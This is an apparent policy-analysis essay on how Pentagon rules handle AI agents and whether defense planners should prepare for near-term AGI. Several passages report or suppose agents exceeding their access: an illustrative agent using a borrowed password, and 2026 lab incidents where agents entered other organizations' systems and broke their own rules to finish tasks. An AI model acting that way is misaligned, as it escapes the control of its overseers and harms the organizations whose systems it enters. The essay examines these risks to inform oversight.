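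The memorandum gives less guidance on what to do when steering fails. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or with lost or leaked data. This leaves out an agent that borrows a password to get its fuel, because its performance has not degraded. The term appears nowhere else in the memorandum, so no agency is required to carry out incident response. Trump was more specific about suppliers, requiring contracts to ensure that no company can disable or secretly change a system on which the military depends. That risk was one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic.

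### Responsible AI in practice

The Department adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and published a strategy for applying them in 2022. One of the five, "governable", applies to any AI the Department uses, armed or not. Engineers must build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended behavior". Read literally, this covers errors, stray weapons and an agent that uses a password to exceed its instructions. However, the principle is an old engineering idea that doesn't depend on expecting machines to form plans. Factory robots, for example, have emergency stops because they might hit somebody.

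A stop button is also useful only if somebody notices the behavior. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for finding targets and processing surveillance. Three officials did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the six responsible-AI tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

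Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a Department instruction. The officials wanted more help from people who know the guidelines, but the office that provides it was badly short of staff.

The Department has been stricter about AI-written software, where it expects ordinary errors. An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 treats such code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record which models they used. Human review might also catch a flaw that an agent inserted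 on purpose, though the instruction seems aimed at accidental bugs.

### Section 1533

The law that created the steering committee on AGI also covers the testing of AI models. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) puts the head of CDAO in charge of a team that must write a common framework for assessing them. The framework has to cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the depth of each assessment should depend on the risk of the intended use. The team had to be set up by June 1, 2026, and has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework. The Department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028.

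A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the Department each year, is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, and is in use for operations or other regular work. The user threshold makes sense for errors, because a flaw in a popular tool affects many people, but it makes less sense for agents. A strike-planning agent with 20 users and access to every database in a headquarters would not need an assessment, while a widely used personnel system might. The section also exempts systems that the Department uses only for research or testing, although an agent can do damage during a test.

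Timing is another difficulty, because under Hegseth's 30-day rule the Department could replace a model several times between the end of the framework and the deadline for the assessments. Congress did ask for guidelines on evaluating future models. The team may also add any other element it considers appropriate, so it could test whether agents respect the limits on their access, but the section doesn't require it to.

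| Document | Errors | Weapons outside their limits | Agents pursuing goals nobody set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Testing across a system's life | Apply to weapons through Directive 3000.09 | A means of shutting down "unintended behavior" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In weapons only | Its main subject | Only inside a weapon, through tests for emergent behavior |
| Section 1533 (2025) | Standards and tests for models | No specific provision | Only through the ethical principles |
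| January 2026 memo | No new safeguard | No new safeguard | Possibly the "imperfect alignment" it accepts |
| June 2026 memorandum | Reliability and robustness | Orders an update of the directive | Steerability and controllability, with no procedure for incidents |
| Software instruction (2026) | Human review of AI-written code | Not covered | Might catch deliberate flaws in code |

### "Imperfect alignment"

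Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy, under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between a system's goals and people's goals. If Hegseth meant the same, he was telling the armed forces to accept agents that sometimes pursue the wrong goal.

He may have meant something more ordinary by "imperfect alignment." The Department of War memo uses forms of "align" twice more, both times to mean consistency with policy. Officials often use the word that way, as GAO did when it asked in a survey whether projects were aligned with the tenets. In a paragraph about deployment speed, the phrase could easily mean that some offices have not yet agreed, or that a project does not yet follow every guideline. The memo does not make clear which meaning was intended, and the ambiguity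 may be deliberate.

The practical effect is similar under either reading. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and his Barrier Removal Board can grant waivers. Offices that skip some coordination to save time will probably also skip some checks that would reveal a badly behaved agent.

The best case for his claim starts with the fact that no weapon or soldier follows instructions perfectly. The 2023 directive accepts this, saying that minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". An armed force that waited for perfect alignment would never deploy anything, while an enemy who took more chances used AI to find its ships. A unit that learns how its agents fail while they are only ordering fuel will also be better prepared for agents with more power. And some threats leave no time for caution, such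 as the missile that Michael wanted to hit within 90 seconds.

This is a convincing argument against waiting for perfection, but the realistic choice is whether to test for a month, a week or not at all. At the May hearing, Michael estimated that the US led China in AI by six to 12 months. An extra month of testing would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, a real loss but hardly a decisive one in peacetime, though it could matter much more in a war.

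Hegseth's comparison also assumes that the harm from a misbehaving system stays small enough to correct. That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts memos, but less so as agents gain ability and access. Unlike one officer's mistake, a flaw in a model that the whole Department uses can appear in thousands of places at once. People also have to notice failures to learn from them, and three of GAO's ten officials could not promise that anyone would be watching for them.

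Caution doesn't always slow adoption, because commanders won't hand important work to an agent they distrust. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents. Evidence that an agent stays within its limits might speed up adoption more than a waiver would.

The claim therefore holds for tools whose mistakes people can see and reverse, but not as a general rule. Section 1533's approach of matching the assessment to the risk is better. If Hegseth used the word as researchers do, his sentence suggests that he expected AI to advance incrementally. Someone who expected AGI within a few years could still put speed first, but would have to argue that coming second is worse than losing control of the AI, a choice Hegseth did not discuss.

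### After the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other organizations' systems without permission. In one case, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, the agents broke their own rules because they could not complete their assigned task any other way. This gave officials a real example of the behavior illustrated by the agent with the password.

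The first political reaction to the incidents came from lawmakers, who were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 5, 2026). The White House had just completed a voluntary testing framework, but this was not a response to the incidents, since Trump had ordered it in June.

In September, after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that winning the AI race was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the United States could not afford to lose it. Népszava credits these remarks to Politico. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, warned that an AI that escapes control and breaks into systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to anyone else. He thought the Department was good at assessing risks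 but had so far avoided its responsibility to assess this one. The newspaper reports the two men's remarks separately, so Blumenthal may not have been answering Meink. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, asked Congress that week to pass new AI rules immediately, including a review procedure and a role for human judgment in the decisions of autonomous systems.

Meink made a point about competition and did not deny, in these remarks, that agents could escape control. His point does not answer Blumenthal, because an American agent out of control on an American network would be a problem even if China had no AI. Cameron Stanley came slightly closer to an answer on September 23, when he conceded that there are "risks with any technology that you're integrating" before rejecting a slowdown, MeriTalk reported. In those words, he put an agent that breaks into a company in the same class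 as any other new equipment.

The Department's largest decision of the following weeks was to expand autonomy. On September 30 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. The Army issued its own plans a day later, with autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems due by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the project's leaders had set further deadlines. The plans show that the incidents had not made Hegseth more hesitant about autonomy. They do not contradict the lessons of the summer, because they concern drones and vehicles more than general agents.

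The clearest defense response came from the NSA, whose AI center helped write the voluntary October guidance on incidents during training and testing. Although the intelligence agencies warned in March about the "risk of AI autonomy," no published Pentagon order appears to limit what AI agents may access on military networks, require a log of their actions or name an official to call if one escapes control.

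The Department may have acted in secret, and it would have good reason to hide the details of its network defenses. Officials may also have believed that the incidents resulted from flaws in the laboratories' test environments that military networks would not repeat. That confidence is harder to share because the Department has not published the revised directive, and some of GAO's ten officials did not know who would be monitoring their systems.

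## Whether defense planners should assume near-term AGI

The Pentagon has detailed rules for weapons that malfunction but very few for AI agents that pursue goals nobody set. Those priorities are sensible if AGI is decades away but hard to defend if it is two years away. Defense researchers disagree about which case planners should prepare for. Some want plans for AGI now. Others think armed forces will adopt AI too slowly for it to change them suddenly, and still others think plans shouldn't depend on a date nobody can know.

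### The case for planning now

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman was Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for an AGI committee four months later. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, argued that AGI is plausible and would have such profound consequences that the government should "plan for it". Three researchers connected with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, added a reason for haste. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, doubt that today's weapons programs can keep up with AI. Put together, the argument has three premises:

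1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. It could upset the balance of power.
3. Armed forces change so slowly that they have to start before it arrives.

On timing, Mitre claims only that AGI is plausible. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1 percent in the field. The security scholar Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, objects that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", but a planner can use Mitre's example without defining AGI, by asking what a million expert programmers would do to military networks. Participants in the Capitol forum described by the Federation of American Scientists similarly preferred to define advanced AI by abilities such as automating much of research or working alone for long periods.

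Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, objects on technical grounds to expecting AGI soon. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), he thinks language models lack an understanding of the world and the capacity to plan, so enlarging them won't produce human-level intelligence. Even so, he said in 2024 that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. His objection makes AGI by 2028 less likely, but AGI remains quite possible within the working life of the ships now under construction.

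Mitre describes two ways AGI could upset the balance of power. One is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim couldn't retaliate in kind. The other is a gradual shift in military contests, for example between forces that hide and forces that search for them. His other three problems are amateurs who build dangerous weapons with AGI's help, an AGI that acts on its own, and a race that makes war more likely.

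The best objection is in Mitre's own testimony, which cites Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. Despite their alarm, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough by November 2025 that could undermine American military superiority. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume Mitre and Horowitz helped edit, disagree about the most important question, whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands.

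Supporters of the premise reply that it doesn't depend on a wonder weapon. Large ships would lose value if AI made them much easier to find, even if each navy acquired the software at its own pace. If adoption determines who benefits, that is also a reason to plan for adoption early.

The premise that armed forces are slow has the best evidence. Generous and colleagues write that defense planning has relied on weapons programs and science keeping pace with each other. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. By contrast, an AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster hardware alone, doubling in speed every 18 months, would not have produced that gain until 2045. At the earlier rate of progress,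 protein folding research would not have matched what AI achieved until the 2070s.

These are some of AI's greatest successes, and an analyst could pick other fields where it has changed little. Faster science also doesn't necessarily speed up weapons development. The three researchers cite nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, but their stability is a computer prediction, and turning one into usable tank armor would take much more work.

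The researchers' argument is stronger for problems whose solutions are easy to check. A team of six mathematicians might spend a million dollars developing one unlikely idea for breaking a code. The researchers estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. With many codes, anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. The researchers also include new ways to detect submarines, which is doubtful because a navy has to test those at sea. The premise is therefore sound for software and codes but weaker for hardware.

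Even if all three premises hold, they support planning for AGI but not assuming it. A planner who assumed AGI by 2028 might cancel submarines, which Mitre doesn't ask for. In their undated essay *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say they treat AGI as a credible possibility because the opposite assumption could leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrives.

### The case that adoption sets the pace

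The opposite conclusion also starts from the slowness of armed forces. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider "normal". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they think it is "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone, because AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period.

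Applied to defense, the argument is that a technology changes military power only after organizations learn to use it, and that armed forces learn slowly. If so, planners will see large changes coming and can adjust along the way, so they are right to treat AI as an incremental change.

Many scholars of military technology think organizations matter most. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges AI by the four parts of a revolution in military affairs: new technology, new systems, new ways of operating and adapted organizations. Only the new technology could come straight from a laboratory. The objection is that some advantages need very few users. A small team with an exceptional model could break into a rival's networks and steal its plans without any retraining of the wider military. The stolen plans would still have to reach a commander who trusts them and has forces ready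 to exploit them, but that might take weeks, whereas adopting electricity took decades.

There is good evidence that governments learn slowly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes from earlier research that public bodies benefit from AI only when their structure, governance and culture change, so better models are not enough. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, by a former Army aviation officer, draws on interviews with Pentagon experts, Ukrainian forces and drone makers. The author expects deep adoption to be especially hard in physical systems such as autonomous drones.

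Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes the best objection in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for military AI, which they say has "unique dynamics". A hospital waits to adopt a new tool because it may face lawsuits if the tool is bad. An armed force fears that its enemy will adopt the tool first, and it can keep its mistakes secret while taxpayers and civilians bear much of the loss. Under the "Test in Ukraine" program, for example, foreign companies try out weapons in combat without waiting months for permits.

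According to Sullivan, Israeli forces in Gaza went from identifying about 50 targets a year to 100 a day with AI tools, more than 700 times as many. He cautions that outsiders cannot say how accurate the tools were.

A supporter of the adoption argument could reply that Israel added software to an existing process for choosing targets. Redesigning an army would take much longer. But doing an old task 700 times as often can change a war as much as a new task would, so the Gaza case also counts against the idea that AI for existing tasks must have modest effects.

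The weakest premise is that planners will see large changes in time. Slow US adoption would be little comfort if China moved faster, and Generous and colleagues believe that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the army. Published Chinese writing suggests a less dramatic picture. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the writers wanted faster kill chains and better logistics, and they complained of scarce data and commanders who don't understand AI, much as American officers might.

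The RAND team warns that journals may not reflect what the Chinese army does. It also found little discussion of AI that escapes control, which is a danger to the United States even if both sides adopt the technology slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of technology, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, raises a further doubt. They note that AI companions surprised most observers, while the predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialized. They conclude that nobody can predict a technology's effects from the technology alone. If so, planners can't count on foreseeing AI's military effects either.

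### The case for plans that fit several futures

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, argue that nobody can forecast AGI reliably, but that some preparations are worthwhile in many possible futures and planners can agree in advance on signs that would make them change course. Language models drafted most of their report's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

AI researchers' forecasts are unstable. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. No AGI forecast has reached its target date yet, so there is no record of which forecasters tend to be right.

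Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, so the uncertainty arguably isn't evenly balanced. The RAND team accepts that the direction is informative, but it doesn't give a weapons program a date it could use. Technology companies' spending doesn't either, and the team considers it a weaker signal than it looks because the companies that invest most often make the boldest forecasts and may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind.

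The AGI Rideout strategy is also based on the claim that some preparations suit many futures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons and keep its options open. They do not present the strategy as a way to win a race to AGI.

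That omission invites the strongest objection, which is that a country that hedges will lose if the first country to build AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting lead. The essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* counters that betting everything on winning is exceptionally risky, because no competitor can predict the pace of progress, its rivals' new weapons or the outcome of a war in which both sides use AI.

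Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers another reply. He borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. Jackson argues that a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead if it suffers fewer damaging AI accidents. His scenarios assume large benefits and vary only the risks, so they show that this could happen but not how likely it is. Endurance would also not help against the perfect cyberattack Mitre describes. Anyone who prefers hedging to racing has to judge that a decisive first strike is improbable, or that racing would make it more likely.

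The agreed signs, or triggers, are the hardest part to get right. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or when it does more than half of AI research. A laboratory might pass either point in secret, or progress after that point might be too fast for any response. The RAND team concedes that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation may come too late. They propose tracking several indicators continuously and having laboratories measure how much of their own research AI does, though they admit that competing companies may be reluctant to share that figure.

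This argument gives planners the best guidance of the three. It combines Mitre's point that the stakes are high with the adoption scholars' point that organizations change slowly, and it doesn't depend on either view of when AGI will arrive. Its main danger is vagueness, since "flexibility" can mean putting off every decision, as it could in the Pentagon's 2023 strategy.

### What models could do when the documents appeared

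METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A 60-minute result means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a professional an hour. The model itself may finish in a few minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its estimates were 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 91-fold in 32 months.

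In the 2023 strategy, officials expected AI to give people faster insights, which was a fair description of what models could do at the time. They couldn't have consulted the trend, which METR didn't publish until March 2025. CDAO asked for agents in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 was released, and Hegseth ordered agents for battle management about six weeks after the release of Opus 4.5. Officials raised their demands roughly as fast as the models improved, but there is little sign that they were planning for future improvements.

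Later measurements are higher and less certain. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a month before the 2026 threat assessment, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In March it corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to about a fifth, so the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 may be too high.

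None of these figures measures AGI. The tasks are mostly software work, and a model could complete very long programming jobs while failing at much office work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that developers may train for benchmarks, improving the scores more than the ability.

The figures are also a poor guide to military value. An agent that fails half of its 12-hour supply plans is no use to a brigade, and METR's tasks don't include an enemy who feeds the agent false reports. The figures can understate a model's value too. Checking one satellite image may take an analyst a few minutes, so a model with a short horizon could be extremely valuable if it checked a million of them.

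### Forecasts and planning horizons

According to Sarma and colleagues, Dario Amodei repeated at Davos in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away. A July list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction.

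Definitions account for some of this gap. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its forecast dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The table compares these forecasts with the periods that official documents cover. It also extends METR's trend from the 320 minutes of November 2025 at the two growth rates in the January table, a doubling every 196 days (the average since 2019) and every 89 days (the average since 2024). A working year here is 2,000 hours.

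| Period | Where officials use it | Task length at the slower rate | At the faster rate | Forecasts that fall inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Annual Threat Assessment | 19 hours | 92 hours | Only the early end of Amodei's |
| Two years | 2025 contracts with laboratories; the AGI committee's term | 71 hours | About 1,600 hours | Most or all of Amodei's range |
| Ten years | "Next decade" in the January 2026 strategy | About 1,000 working years | About 6 billion working years | Amodei's and Metaculus's, but neither of the institute's medians |

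The last row is absurd because no employer has a task that takes six billion years. The trend is of some help to a planner looking a year or two ahead, but of none for the 2030s.

The analysts were looking only one year ahead, so they had good reason to leave AGI out of their main list of threats. Only the boldest forecasters expected it that soon. A two-year contract was long enough to justify a clause about AGI, even if officials doubted Anthropic's forecast.

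Ten-year plans, however, should include AGI as one case, even if the planner trusts the later forecasts. A median of 2050 is compatible with a real chance of AGI by 2036. For the Columbia-class submarines, even the institute's date of 2050 is only 19 years after the first boat is due.

What planners can do still depends on exactly when AGI arrives. An essay in Lawfare argues that even a delay in the arrival of superintelligent AI would change the right policy, and that AGI in 2037 would still come earlier than surveyed researchers predict on average. With one year's notice, the Pentagon could do little more than restrict access to its networks, while ten years would give it time to redesign its forces.

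### A plan that prepares for AGI without predicting it

Such a plan would set out what the Department will do if certain abilities appear. It could be fairly short, and the AGI committee's report would be a natural place for it. Its main parts would also be useful if AGI came late or never:

| Part | What it would contain | Use without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Tasks that would change military plans, such as running six months of supply for an army corps | Gives testers a standard for ordinary models |
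| Triggers | A measurable sign, an official who watches for it and a deadline for the response | Catches smaller surprises |
| Decisions made in advance | Who tests a new system, who may use it and what officers must still decide | Speeds up normal approvals |
| Exercises | War games in which AGI appears at a rival, at an American company or outside anyone's control | Trains leaders for other technological shocks |
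| Long-lived weapons | A review, before each major contract, of which AI abilities would make the weapon obsolete | Encourages designs that engineers can change |
| Access and money | Contract rights to unreleased models, and a small reserve | Shortens the wait for new models |
| Fallbacks | Practice in fighting without AI and in cutting off an agent | Protects units against jamming and hacking |

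The Pentagon could adapt the exercises from RAND's existing Day After AGI series, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response. In its version, the Pentagon could ask service chiefs which programs they would stop that week.

Some changes to military forces also seem sensible even without knowing when AGI will arrive. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND paper, recommends using AI to support large numbers of systems, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which lets junior officers act on a commander's intent without waiting for orders. Such a force would depend less on any one headquarters or network, so it should also cope better if a rival's AI broke into one of them.

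The Department would need new tests before it could use triggers. At METR's faster rate, models would be able to complete software tasks that take two working weeks by late 2026, which is about the level at which the RAND team would reconsider long timelines. METR's tasks can't show whether models have reached that level, because they aren't a reliable measure beyond 16 hours. The Department could pay for tests that use longer tasks, include military work, and require a success rate well above 50 percent.

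The plan should also list signs that AGI is further off than people feared, such as two years without much progress on those tests or a collapse in private investment. If those signs appeared, officials could cut the exercises to one a year and return the reserve to other programs.
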